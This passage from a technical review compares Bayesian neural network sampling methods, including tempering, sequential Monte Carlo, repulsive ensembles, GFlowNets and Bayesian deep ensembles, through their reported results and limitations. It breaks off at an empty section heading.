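Deng and colleagues also replace the hot chains with plain SGD. Its batch noise acts like heat, and under certain assumptions the temperature is proportional to the learning rate. Li and colleagues use the same effect more cautiously, estimating the variance of the gradient noise and adding only as much further noise as the intended temperature requires. In Deng and colleagues' method, the exact temperatures are unknown, so the usual swap rule is unavailable. The algorithm instead swaps two neighbouring chains whenever the hotter one's estimated energy is lower by more than a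 threshold. It adjusts the threshold until swaps happen at a chosen rate, and the learning rates until all neighbouring pairs swap equally often.

The resulting sampler no longer targets the exact posterior. Deng and colleagues bound its error by $\Delta/(1 - \rho)$, where $\Delta$ is the largest error in one step and $\rho$ measures how slowly the exact sampler converges. If $\rho$ is 0.999, the bound is 1,000 times $\Delta$. They don't calculate $\Delta$ or $\rho$ for a network.

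In a two-dimensional test with 25 modes and noisy energies, 16 chains with a window of 8 made 45 round trips per 1,000 iterations, compared with 18 for strict alternation, and approximated the distribution accurately. For CIFAR-100, Deng and colleagues first trained ten networks separately for 300 epochs each, then ran the ten chains for 500 epochs each. The cyclical chain ran for 5,000 epochs to match the ten chains' combined total. The table gives test accuracy, followed by the negative log-likelihood summed over the test images.

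| Method | ResNet20 | ResNet32 | ResNet56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long cyclical chain (HMC version) | 76.26% / 8,198 | 78.54% / 7,401 | 81.78% / 6,460 |
| Ten separate SGD runs, averaged | 76.59% / 7,902 | 79.02% / 7,204 | 81.49% / 6,553 |
| Ten chains, strict alternation | 76.84% / 7,964 | 79.34% / 7,152 | 81.72% / 6,534 |
| Ten chains, windowed swaps | 77.37% / 7,741 | 79.54% / 7,019 | 82.02% / 6,439 |

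Windowed swapping gave the best results on all three networks. It beat ten separate runs by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points in accuracy and by 0.01 to 0.02 in negative log-likelihood per image. On ResNet56, its improvement in likelihood over the cyclical chain was within the reported error margins.

These gains are real but small, and it is hard to tell how much of them comes from crossing between modes. The ten chains started from ten separately trained networks, so they covered ten regions before the first swap. The tempered chains also used learning rates from 0.005 to 0.02, while the separate runs all used 0.005. The comparison between windowed swaps and strict alternation is cleaner because only the window differs, and in that comparison the extra round trips improved results by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Neither comparison tests whether the cold chain spent the right share of its time in each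 mode, which was the reason for building such a sampler.

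## The case for samplers that move many points at once

Parallel tempering reaches a new mode only when a setting of the weights travels the full length of the temperature ladder. Population methods start many points in different parts of weight space, so different points can settle in different modes without climbing a ridge. The points can also all move at the same time on separate processors. However, ten or a hundred points may be too few to represent the posterior, which may have far more modes.

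### From the prior to the posterior in steps

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) begins with the prior, which is easy to sample, and brings in the data gradually. With $L(\theta)$ for the likelihood and $\pi_0(\theta)$ for the prior, it passes through the distributions

$$\pi_j(\theta) \propto L(\theta)^{\lambda_j}\, \pi_0(\theta), \qquad 0 = \lambda_0 < \lambda_1 < \dots < \lambda_J = 1.$$

At an exponent of 0 the data have no influence, and at 1 the distribution is the posterior. Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, apply the algorithm to neural networks. A population of $N$ points goes through these steps:

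1. Draw $N$ points from the prior.
2. Choose the next exponent $\lambda_j$ and give each point a weight $w_i \propto L(\theta_i)^{\lambda_j - \lambda_{j-1}}$, scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Resample: draw $N$ points from the current ones in proportion to their weights, so that points that fit the data well get copied and others disappear.
4. Move each point with several MCMC steps, such as HMC, that target $\pi_j$. This separates the copies.
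5. Repeat from step 2 until the exponent reaches 1.

The size of each step depends on the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. Ten equal weights give 10, but if one point has half the total weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the value is 3.6. Liang and colleagues raise the exponent until the effective sample size falls to half of $N$, so that resampling doesn't copy one point too often.

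Suppose the one-weight network with modes at $-5$ and $5$ has a Gaussian prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5. Under the prior, the density is higher at the midpoint than at either mode. At an exponent of 0.1, the midpoint still has 48% of the density at $x = 5$, so points move freely between the two sides. At an exponent of 0.5, it has only 0.35%, and crossings become rare. Resampling can still correct the balance after that. If points on one side have higher weights, resampling copies points there and removes them from the other side, without any point crossing the ridge.

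However, resampling can't put a point into an empty mode. If a mode holds 1% of the probability when points can no longer cross the ridges, a population of ten misses it 90% of the time and one of 32 misses it 72% of the time. The narrow modes that make tempering fail are a problem here too, because they hold little probability while the likelihood is still flattened.

### Weighing one population against another

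SMC also estimates the normalizing constant $Z = \int L(\theta)\,\pi_0(\theta)\,d\theta$, which an ordinary chain does not provide. If $Z_j$ is the constant for $\pi_j$, then the average of $L(\theta)^{\lambda_j - \lambda_{j-1}}$ over $\pi_{j-1}$ is exactly $Z_j/Z_{j-1}$. The points that have just sampled $\pi_{j-1}$ give an estimate of this average, and multiplying the estimates from all the steps gives

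$$\hat Z = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta_{j-1}^i)^{\lambda_j - \lambda_{j-1}}.$$

Nested sampling, another population method, estimates the same constant by a different route.

Liang and colleagues run $P$ separate populations and combine them correctly by averaging their results with weights proportional to each population's estimate $\hat Z$. Suppose the modes at $-5$ and $5$ have weights 0.9 and 0.1, and half the populations end up entirely in one mode and half in the other. Pooling them equally gives a mean of 0 instead of $-4$, the same error as with stuck chains. With no other source of error, the populations at $-5$ give an estimate of $1.8Z$ and those at $5$ give $0.2Z$. Weighting by these estimates restores the shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the mean of $-4$.

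For a real network, the estimates are noisy, and the weights magnify the noise. An error of 5 in $\log \hat Z$ changes a population's weight by a factor of about 148, so one population can dominate the average by accident. An error of that size is easy to make when the log-likelihood is a sum over thousands of training examples.

Liang and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most $C/(NP)$, so it shrinks in proportion to the number of populations even if each one stays small. Among other conditions, the proof requires each round of MCMC moves to mix strongly, meaning that a point's chance of landing in any given region must be at least a fixed fraction of the chance from any other starting point. If the modes are isolated, that fraction is tiny and $C$ can be very large. The theorem therefore guarantees eventual convergence but doesn't show that a practical number of populations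 is enough.

SMC had an advantage on a small multimodal target, a mixture of two Gaussians with weights 0.2 and 0.8. Every method started from a Gaussian centred between the modes, and only SMC converged to the right answer, while one long HMC chain and many short ones did not. Liang and colleagues add that SMC can also struggle in high dimensions.

### The time that more processors cannot save

The points within a population can move in parallel. On 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, a population of 32 points took 58,400 seconds on one processor core and 1,825 seconds on 32 cores, a speed-up of 32. A single HMC chain on the same hardware sped up by a factor of only 7.8. Separate populations don't need to communicate until the end, so adding more takes almost no extra time.

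The steps still have to happen in order, so extra processors cannot reduce the running time below a certain minimum. Liang and colleagues put this minimum at more than ten times the time needed to train one network. They measure it in epochs, with one gradient evaluation per epoch. On the digits, a population that ran for 906 epochs reached an accuracy of 82.1%, and combining four such populations raised this to only 83.0%. A single population with longer HMC trajectories reached 84.9% after 2,040 epochs and 85.5% after about 16,000.

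The main comparison uses a reduced task, with 1,200 training images of the digits 0 to 7 and a network of 6,320 parameters. The unfamiliar inputs are images of 8 and 9, white noise, and familiar digits with added noise. Every method in the table except the long reference run had roughly the time it takes to train one network. The last column gives the average epistemic entropy on the unfamiliar inputs.

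| Method | Networks averaged | Epochs in sequence | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Epistemic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 1 | 160 | 92.32% | 0.253 | 0 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 176 | 92.39% | 0.246 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 80 | 178 | 92.54% | 0.239 | 0.133 |
| SMC | 10 | 173 | 79.74% | 0.623 | 0.045 |
| Short HMC chains | 10 | 160 | 78.41% | 1.273 | 0.598 |
| Anchored SMC, one population | 10 | 170 | 92.17% | 0.267 | 0.202 |
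| Anchored SMC, eight populations | 80 | 178 | 93.26% | 0.226 | 0.378 |
| Anchored HMC chains | 10 | 160 | 92.96% | 0.233 | 0.459 |
| Anchored HMC chains | 80 | 160 | 93.12% | 0.231 | 0.531 |
| Long HMC reference run | many | 20,000 | 93.61% | 0.222 | 0.713 |

With so little time, SMC is almost 13 percentage points less accurate than the deep ensemble (several networks trained independently, whose predictions are averaged). The long reference run is the most accurate, and its epistemic entropy on unfamiliar inputs is nearly six times that of the ten-network ensemble. Increasing the ensemble from 10 networks to 80 barely narrows the gap.

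The paper gives the length of the reference run as 200,000 epochs in the text but 20,000 in the table of results. Its appendix lists three runs, and the reported accuracy of 93.61% comes from the one with 20,000 epochs. Accuracy was 94.77% after 200,000 epochs and 95.13% after 1.8 million, so the "gold standard" run had not converged. One of the longer runs also had higher epistemic entropy on the unfamiliar inputs, about 0.90 on average, which suggests that the table understates how far the ensemble falls short.

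High epistemic entropy alone is not good evidence of coverage. The short HMC chains come closer to the reference value than any other method run without an anchor, but they have the worst predictions in the table. They started from random draws from the prior and had no time to fit the data, so they disagree even about familiar digits. SMC has lower epistemic entropy than the ensemble because resampling fills the population with copies of a few points, and the short MCMC runs don't move the copies far enough apart.

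### Anchoring the population to a trained network

Liang and colleagues restore the accuracy by changing the prior. They first train a network in the ordinary way, obtaining weights $\hat\theta$, and then replace the original prior $N(0, vI)$ with

$$N(\hat\theta,\; s\,v\,I), \qquad s < \tfrac12.$$

With $v = 0.1$ and $s = 0.1$, the prior standard deviation of each weight falls from 0.32 to 0.1, and the prior is centred on a network that already predicts well, so the population starts close to good solutions. In the table, eight anchored SMC populations beat the 80-network ensemble in accuracy and likelihood, with almost three times its epistemic entropy. The 160 epochs for anchored HMC don't include training the anchor, which takes about as long.

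The extra disagreement was useful. Liang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the uncertainty estimates to flag inputs that were unfamiliar or that the network would get wrong. They measured how often it scored such an input higher than one the network got right. The rate was 85.5% for the ten-network ensemble, 82.4% for one anchored SMC population, 88.4% for eight such populations, and 88.5% for ten anchored HMC chains.

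But the anchored sampler no longer targets the original posterior. It uses the data twice, to place the prior and to compute the likelihood, and the narrow prior penalizes any mode far from the trained network. The convergence theorem still applies, but to the anchored distribution. The results therefore support sampling widely around a good solution, but are only weak evidence for covering many modes.

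The experiments on film reviews (IMDb) and CIFAR-10 images are even weaker evidence about separate modes. In the anchored versions, the sampler changes only the last layer, a linear classifier on frozen features from a pretrained network. The posterior of such a classifier has a single peak when the prior is Gaussian. The experiments do confirm the trouble with copies, since ten points that shared a few ancestors badly understated the spread even with only one mode to cover. On photographs from classes outside CIFAR-10, one anchored SMC population had an epistemic entropy of 0.0025, compared with 0.049 for the ensemble and 0.203 for eight populations.

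### Networks that repel one another

A repulsive ensemble trains several networks side by side and adds a force that pushes them apart. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, update each of $n$ networks by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon \left( \nabla_{w_i} \log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_{j} \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_{j} k(w_i, w_j)} \right), \qquad k(w_i, w_j) = e^{-\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2 / h}.$$

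The first term is ordinary training. The function $k$ measures how similar two networks are, and $h$ sets the range of the force. The fraction estimates the slope of the population's log density, so subtracting it moves networks out of crowded areas. The two terms cancel where the population is distributed like the posterior. The estimate becomes exact as $n$ grows to infinity, and D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the population then converges to the posterior.

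With few networks, the repulsion acts mainly between those in the same mode. In the one-weight example with $h = 1$, two points that start near $-5$ settle at about $-5.52$ and $-4.48$. The repulsion between them never exceeds 0.56, while the slope that pulls a point back from the ridge reaches 4.4, so neither point can leave. If one point starts on each side of the ridge, the force between them is nearly zero.

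Another drawback of repulsion in weight space is that it need not make the predictions differ, since two networks can be far apart only because one is a relabelling of the other. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried repulsion in function space. This version compares the networks' predictions on a batch of training inputs, computes how they should move apart, and uses the derivatives of the predictions to convert that into a change of weights. Others have applied repulsion to internal features or to the gradients with respect to the input, according to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024).

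On a regression problem with one input and two clusters of training data, plain ensembles and ensembles with weight-space repulsion failed to show the uncertainty in the gap between the clusters, while function-space repulsion closely matched HMC. The results on images were mixed. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using handwritten digits and house numbers, respectively, as the unfamiliar inputs. The table gives ranges because they tested three ways of estimating the repulsive force. "Detection" is the probability that an unfamiliar image receives a higher predictive entropy than a familiar one.

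| | Plain ensemble | Weight-space repulsion | Function-space repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST accuracy | 91.12% | 91.20–91.31% | 91.19–91.26% |
| FashionMNIST negative log-likelihood | 0.129 | 0.128–0.130 | 0.124–0.125 |
| FashionMNIST detection | 0.958 | 0.960–0.968 | 0.969–0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 85.55% | 85.64–85.90% | 84.76–84.89% |
| CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood | 0.277 | 0.275–0.276 | 0.282–0.288 |
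| CIFAR-10 detection | 0.843 | 0.832–0.838 | 0.791–0.795 |

Function-space repulsion gave small gains on the easier task but worsened every result in the table on the harder one, CIFAR-10. D'Angelo and Fortuin write that all their methods were more accurate than plain ensembles, but on CIFAR-10 that is true only of the weight-space versions. Function-space repulsion made the CIFAR-10 networks disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. When disagreement was used to detect those inputs, the score rose from 0.736 for the plain ensemble to between 0.752 and 0.758, still well below the 0.843 that the plain ensemble achieves with entropy.

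*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for such modest gains. It compares a plain ensemble with two variants, one with Langevin noise added to each network's training and one with both noise and repulsion. It proves that both variants converge to a unique best distribution, which for the noisy variant can be the Bayesian posterior. A plain ensemble has no such guarantee, because the starting distribution determines how often each minimum appears. Yet across eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the best average test likelihood on three, the noisy variant on three and the repulsive variant on two.

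The guarantee for the repulsive variant requires infinitely many networks and unlimited time. Wild and colleagues argue that real ensembles have far fewer networks than the loss has minima, so each network settles into its own minimum and stays there. They illustrate this with 20 points on a one-dimensional loss that has 2,000 equally good minima. Sixteen of the points had a minimum to themselves, and all three methods left the points in almost the same places. Noise only made the points jitter around their minima, and few points were close enough to repel each other.

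*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025), a study of climate prediction, cites both papers for the view that ensembles with convergence guarantees don't beat plain ones. That view is too strong for the FashionMNIST results but is a fair description of the rest of the evidence.

### Samplers that learn where to draw

Another approach is to train a generator whose output follows the posterior. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object in small steps, such as adding one edge at a time to a graph. Training adjusts the probabilities of the steps until the network produces each finished object $x$ with probability proportional to a given reward $R(x)$. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the network samples the posterior.

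One training rule, trajectory balance, requires that every path $s_0 \to s_1 \to \dots \to x$ satisfies

$$Z \prod_t P_F(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = R(x) \prod_t P_B(s_t \mid s_{t+1}).$$

Here $P_F$ is the probability of each forward step, $P_B$ is the probability of undoing it, and $Z$ is a learned constant. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. The backward probabilities of all the paths that lead to $x$ add up to 1, so summing the equation over those paths shows that the network generates $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$.

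In the 2023 workshop talk *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, Bengio argues that such a sampler avoids the problem of mixing between modes. Each draw starts afresh, so a trained network can produce an object from one mode and then one from another without passing through anything in between. Bengio acknowledges that training still has to explore to discover the modes. The training rules remain valid for paths chosen by any exploratory method, without reweighting. The hope is that modes follow a pattern, so that a network trained on some of them can predict where others are. If they don't, nothing leads the sampler to generate a mode that training never visited.

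Bengio's examples are posteriors over causal graphs, which are discrete. Fard (2025), in *Benchmarking GFlowNets against MCMC*, tested the argument on another discrete problem, a grid with eight dimensions and eight positions along each, or 16.8 million points. The reward had 256 peaks, one at each corner. With wide peaks, the best of three GFlowNet training rules found 38 peaks, while 2,048 Metropolis-Hastings chains that all started in the same corner found 8. The chains did better with narrower peaks. At the narrowest setting they found 11 and the best GFlowNet found 3, because most training paths had almost no reward to learn from.

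Training a GFlowNet took about 1,500 seconds, while the chains finished in under three, so the comparison doesn't show what the chains could do with equal time or with varied starting points. It also counts the peaks without checking whether the samplers visit them in the right proportions. Fard's grid and Bengio's causal graphs are not posteriors over network weights, which have far more possible settings. Allowing eight values for each of the 6,320 weights in Liang and colleagues' small digit classifier would give about $10^{5{,}707}$ settings.

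*Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* does deal with continuous weights. It learns a proposal distribution $\mu$, from which it can draw independent points and whose density it can calculate. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw a set of points from $\mu$, and make a moved copy of each one with an MCMC step such as Langevin dynamics.
2. Give every original and every moved copy a weight proportional to $(\pi(x)/\mu(x))^{\varepsilon}$, where $\pi$ is the target density and $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1.
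3. Resample from both sets, taking a share $\lambda$ from the originals and the rest from the moved copies.
4. Fit a new proposal, such as a mixture of Gaussians, to the result.

The sampler explores through the moved copies. If one reaches a probable region where $\mu$ is very small, it gets a large weight, and the next proposal shifts towards that region. In a ten-dimensional test with 1,024 modes, the distance between the learned and true distributions was 20.4 with originals only and 0.8 when moved copies made up a fifth of the mixture. Both the proposal and the target in this test were products of two-dimensional mixtures, which made the fit much easier than it would be for an unknown posterior.

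The paper proves that, for a fixed $\varepsilon$, an idealized version of the method reduces its divergence from the target by a factor of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ per round. The guarantee does not generally hold once the fitting step is included. A proposal with too few components can merge modes that the points have already reached.

The neural network experiment used synthetic data and a 550-parameter network with 20 inputs and one hidden layer of 25 neurons. The proposal was a mixture of 20 Gaussians. Over ten runs, the average test negative log-likelihood was 0.129, compared with 0.202 for a diffusion-based sampler and 0.222 for Langevin dynamics with a Metropolis-Hastings test. The standard deviation across runs was 0.071, four to six times that of the other two methods, so a single run could easily show little of this advantage.

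These scores don't show how many modes the sampler found. The 25 hidden neurons alone give every solution about $10^{25}$ relabelled copies, and 20 Gaussians can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Missing relabelled copies doesn't harm the predictions, however. The paper describes the score as the test log-likelihood averaged over sampled weights, which would also favour a proposal concentrated on a few well-fitting settings. It leaves deep architectures to future work.

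## The case for many separate chains, combined afterwards

Tempering and population methods spend much of their computation on moving points between modes or keeping the modes in the right proportions. A simpler plan is to let every chain stay in the mode where it starts. Ordinary training finds good modes quickly, so one can train several networks from different random starts, run a chain from each, and pool the samples. The chains don't have to cross the low-probability regions between modes or communicate with each other. However, this plan doesn't determine how much weight each mode should get.

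### From deep ensembles to Bayesian deep ensembles

The plan builds on the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It consists of $K$ networks with the same architecture, each trained from its own random starting weights. If $\hat w_k$ stands for the trained weights of network $k$, the prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, \hat w_k).$$

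This has the same form as a Bayesian model average with $K$ draws, but the trained networks sit near peaks of the posterior and are not draws from it. The ensemble therefore leaves out the spread within each mode. This hardly matters in the one-weight example with modes at $-5$ and $5$, where the true variance is 26 and an ensemble split evenly between the two peaks has a variance of 25. It can matter much more in a network with many weights, because small effects add up. Suppose that moving any one of 700 weights by one posterior standard deviation changes an output by 0.1, and that the weights vary independently. Within a single mode, the output then has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{700}$, or about 2.6, which a single trained network does not show.

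A Bayesian deep ensemble captures the width of each mode by sampling around each trained network. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Connecting the Dots* after finding that chains started from untrained weights often failed. They tested small networks on regression problems and checked whether each chain could at least beat linear regression. HMC chains with fixed settings did so in only 1% of the experiments. The no-U-turn sampler (NUTS), a self-tuning form of HMC, did much better, but it became less reliable as the networks grew. It also worked poorly with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. If many of these units start out inactive, the chain begins in a region of very low probability, its proposals land in the same region, and it hardly moves.

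The procedure works as follows:

1. Train $K$ networks from different random starts, as for a deep ensemble.
2. Start one chain at each trained network, with the prior and likelihood unchanged.
3. Run a warm-up and discard it. In high dimensions, most of the probability lies away from the peak: a typical draw from a 700-dimensional Gaussian is about 26 standard deviations from the centre.
4. Collect $S$ samples from each chain.
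5. Average the predictions of all $K \times S$ sampled networks, with equal weights.

With no warm-up and one sample per chain, this method is a deep ensemble. Liang and colleagues also start their anchored populations near a trained network, but they replace the prior with a narrow one around that network. Here only the starting points depend on training, and each chain still targets the original posterior.

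Sommer and colleagues compared the two kinds of ensemble on six datasets, using NUTS, a warm-up of only 100 steps, and networks with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. The table gives the log predictive density on test data, which can be positive because the outputs are continuous.

| Dataset | Deep ensemble | Bayesian, 10 samples | Bayesian, 100 samples | Bayesian, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
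| Airfoil | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Bikesharing | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Concrete | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Energy | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.94 | 2.06 |
| Protein | −1.05 | −0.78 | −0.77 | −0.75 |
| Yacht | 2.55 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 3.08 |

On four of the six datasets, most of the improvement comes with the first ten samples. On concrete, the gain builds up more slowly, and on energy, the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The root mean squared error of point predictions on concrete was 0.32 for the deep ensemble, 0.70 for the Bayesian ensemble with 100 samples, and 0.31 with 1,000. The 0.70 figure varied greatly between runs, so a few stray samples may have caused it.

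A dozen chains can be enough even though a small network can have more than $10^{200}$ relabelled copies of each solution. Missing copies don't affect the predictions, and the remaining modes may be less separate than they look. In a seven-layer network, Sommer and colleagues found that different chains occupied distinct clusters in the first-layer weights but overlapped much more in the deeper layers. They conjecture that the chains need to cover only a few distinct arrangements of the early layers, which fits their results. Predictions improved with more chains, up to the maximum of 12, and prediction intervals that had been too narrow came to contain the true value about as often as they should.

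### Chains that steer at constant speed

With NUTS, sampling still takes far longer than training. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, replaced NUTS with microcanonical Langevin dynamics, a recent sampler that Robnik and Seljak developed outside the neural network literature. In HMC, the ball speeds up as it rolls downhill and slows down as it climbs. Here the ball always moves at the same speed, and the gradient only steers it. Let $u$ be the direction of travel, a vector of length 1, and $d$ the number of weights. The motion follows

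$$d\theta = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla \log p(\theta \mid D)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dW\right).$$

The matrix $I - uu^\top$ removes the part of the gradient along the direction of travel, and the rest turns the path towards higher density. The term $dW$ is random noise, and $\eta$ controls how quickly the path loses its earlier direction. The equation does not apply to the one-weight example, because a path in one dimension cannot turn.

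With infinitely small steps, the posterior is a stationary distribution of this motion for any $\eta$, including zero. HMC, by contrast, needs fresh random momentum to sample correctly. Noise still helps the microcanonical chain reach unexplored regions.

Finite steps introduce an error, which Sommer and colleagues monitor rather than remove with a Metropolis-Hastings test. Energy errors grow with the number of weights, so a large network would need very small steps to keep the test's acceptance rate up. Exact motion would conserve energy, so the variance of the energy error, divided by the number of weights, indicates how inaccurate the steps are. The algorithm adjusts the step size to hold this figure at a target, which falls from 0.5 to 0.1 during the warm-up. Each chain therefore moves from rough exploration to more accurate sampling, as in one cycle of the cyclical sampler described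 earlier, but many chains do this at the same time.

Each chain takes 40,000 steps to tune its step size, 10,000 to tune the noise, and 10,000 to collect samples. Every step needs two gradient evaluations, for a total of 120,000 per chain. NUTS often needs more than 90,000 evaluations for the warm-up alone, and the number varies from chain to chain, which makes it harder to run many chains in parallel efficiently. The microcanonical ensembles were up to ten times faster than ensembles based on NUTS, and their predictions were as good or better.

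These gradients use the whole dataset, which is impractical for large image collections. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) replace the added noise $\eta\,dW$ with the noise from small batches in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*. In the limit of small steps, this leaves the posterior unchanged if the batch noise is equally strong in every direction. Real batch noise is usually much stronger in some directions than in others, and they prove that the chain then samples the wrong distribution.

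They correct for this by keeping a running estimate of the noise in each weight's gradient and rescaling the weights so that the noise is roughly even. In a test on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with uneven, correlated noise, rescaling reduced a measure of squared bias from 0.50 to 0.055, compared with 0.19 for SGLD. The correction is incomplete because it treats each weight separately and omits a term for how the scaling changes as the chain moves.

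A second problem appeared in larger networks, where chains with a fixed or steadily shrinking step size became unstable on an image classifier with 428,000 weights. Sommer and colleagues therefore compare the energy error of each step with the recent distribution of errors. If the error is above the 98th percentile, the algorithm undoes the step and sets the momentum to zero. It also shrinks the step size by 2% when errors are large and increases it by 2% when they are small. They call the complete method pSMILE. The rule for undoing steps takes less computation than a Metropolis-Hastings test but doesn't guarantee correct sampling, even within one mode.

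On small regression problems, they compared a version with rescaling but a fixed step size against the full-data sampler, giving both the same number of passes through the data. The log predictive density was 0.633 against 0.665 on the airfoil data and 0.221 against 0.226 on bikesharing. A clear gap remained on the energy data, at 2.018 against 2.204, although they write that this version closes the gap entirely.

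### Reusing the optimizer's measurements

A chain that starts from a trained network usually spends part of its warm-up learning which directions are steep. Training has already collected similar information. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, keeps a running average $\nu$ of each weight's squared gradient and uses it to scale the updates. Schlager, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry*, pass these averages on to a stochastic-gradient version of HMC as masses:

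$$M = \mathrm{diag}\left(\sqrt{\nu_T} + \epsilon\right),$$

where $T$ is the last training step and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A weight with a large mass moves less for the same momentum, so the sampler takes shorter steps in steep directions and longer ones in flat directions. They also tried masses based on the final squared gradient and on the square of AdamW's running average gradient. Using one mass for each layer instead of one for each weight made the sampler more stable.

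On CIFAR-10, the log predictive density was −0.305 for the deep ensemble, −0.264 for sampling with equal masses, and between −0.264 and −0.258 for the three kinds of optimizer-based mass. None of these samplers had a warm-up. Most of the gain over the deep ensemble came from sampling, and using the optimizer's measurements to set the masses added little. Equal masses did best on a text task. However, Schlager and colleagues chose the best step size for each method, which favors equal masses because their performance falls sharply when the step size is wrong.

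A sampler that learned its own masses during a warm-up reached only −0.294. Its chains ended up with very similar masses, even though training had given each one different values. Schlager and colleagues suggest that the ensemble lost diversity as a result, which may explain the weaker predictions. But similar masses don't prove that the networks themselves became alike.

### Parallel or sequential exploration

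Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that running chains in parallel is the right way to explore a network's posterior. In high dimensions, successive samples from one chain remain similar for a long time, so a chain that must visit modes one after another makes slow progress. Optimizers reach regions with good predictions much faster, and independent training runs tend to reach different regions. A sampler started in one of these regions only has to explore locally, which it does well. On this view, finding starting points matters more than designing a better sampler. Sommer and Rügamer also say that, from a good start, sampling now takes about as long as training.

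Sommer and Rügamer illustrate the argument on the airfoil data with a network of three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. One chain with 1,000 samples matched the log predictive density of a deep ensemble of 35 networks, which took longer to train even with ten processor cores. This is strong evidence for sampling over training more networks, at least on a small problem. But the result comes from a single chain, so it doesn't show that parallel exploration matters. If anything, it shows how much a network can gain from one mode. Sommer and Rügamer themselves attribute the advantage to local exploration rather than to the size of the ensemble.

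Their evidence from larger networks comes from the pSMILE experiments by Sommer and colleagues. The experiments used an 11.2-million-parameter ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a 22-million-parameter vision transformer trained on Imagenette, a set of about 13,000 photographs. Every method in the table used several separately trained networks, eight for the ResNet and four for the transformer.

| Method | ResNet-18, log predictive density | ResNet-18, accuracy | Transformer, log predictive density | Transformer, accuracy |
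|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 89.95% | −0.986 | 76.88% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | −0.291 | 91.04% | −0.784 | 75.78% |
| Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.40% | −0.782 | 76.38% |
| pSMILE | −0.260 | 91.35% | −0.771 | 77.32% |

To two decimal places, pSMILE scored −0.26 on the ResNet and −0.77 on the transformer, compared with −0.30 and −0.99 for the deep ensemble. The geometric mean of the probability it gave the correct label was about 4% higher than the ensemble's on the ResNet and 24% higher on the transformer. Accuracy on the transformer rose by only 0.4 percentage points, so sampling mainly improved the probabilities.

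The methods used the same number of starting points but different amounts of computation. Each ResNet chain took 15,000 steps after training, equivalent to about 150 more passes through the images. A larger ensemble might have closed part of the gap, and of the two experiments, only the airfoil one allows for that.

Sommer and Rügamer leave cyclical SGLD out of their summary of these results, although it bears directly on their argument because it explores sequentially within each chain. On the ResNet it tied with pSMILE, with a difference of 0.0014 that is well within the variation between runs. Both methods used eight separate starts, so the tie shows that further exploration within each chain neither helped nor hurt much. Deng and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they compared ten separate training runs with one long cyclical chain, and neither approach did better on every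 network. The evidence therefore supports parallel chains as a practical choice, since they finish sooner on parallel hardware, but it doesn't show that they consistently predict better for the same total computation.

The largest image network in the argument has 73 million parameters. Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, sample around trained networks with a form of Langevin dynamics that includes a velocity $v$:

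$$d\theta = v\,dt, \qquad dv = \nabla \log p(\theta \mid D)\,dt - \gamma v\,dt + \sqrt{2\gamma}\,dW.$$

The friction $\gamma$ slows the motion, and the noise keeps it going. The main contribution is a batch scheme that divides the data into random batches, uses each batch once, and then goes through the same batches in reverse order. The symmetry cancels much of the error that batches normally cause. Halving the step size roughly halves the bias with ordinary random batches, but cuts it to about a quarter with this scheme. The proof assumes a posterior with a single bowl-shaped peak, so it covers sampling within a mode but not the balance between modes.

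Sommer and Rügamer report a negative log-likelihood of 0.31 for this sampler, compared with 0.56 for the baseline, and a fall in calibration error from 0.014 to 0.005. The baseline is stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points in training to produce one network. The result shows that sampling is feasible at this size and can beat a single averaged network, but not whether it beats a deep ensemble. The dataset is also unclear, because Sommer and Rügamer list it as CIFAR-10, while Paulin and colleagues name Fashion-MNIST, Celeb-A and chest X-rays as their three datasets.

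A common objection is that nobody can tell whether such chains have converged. Sommer and Rügamer accept this and describe sampling as an approximate method that should be judged by whether it approximates the posterior better than the alternatives. However, most of their evidence is about predictions, and a pooled set of chains can predict well and still give the modes the wrong weights.

### How much each chain should count

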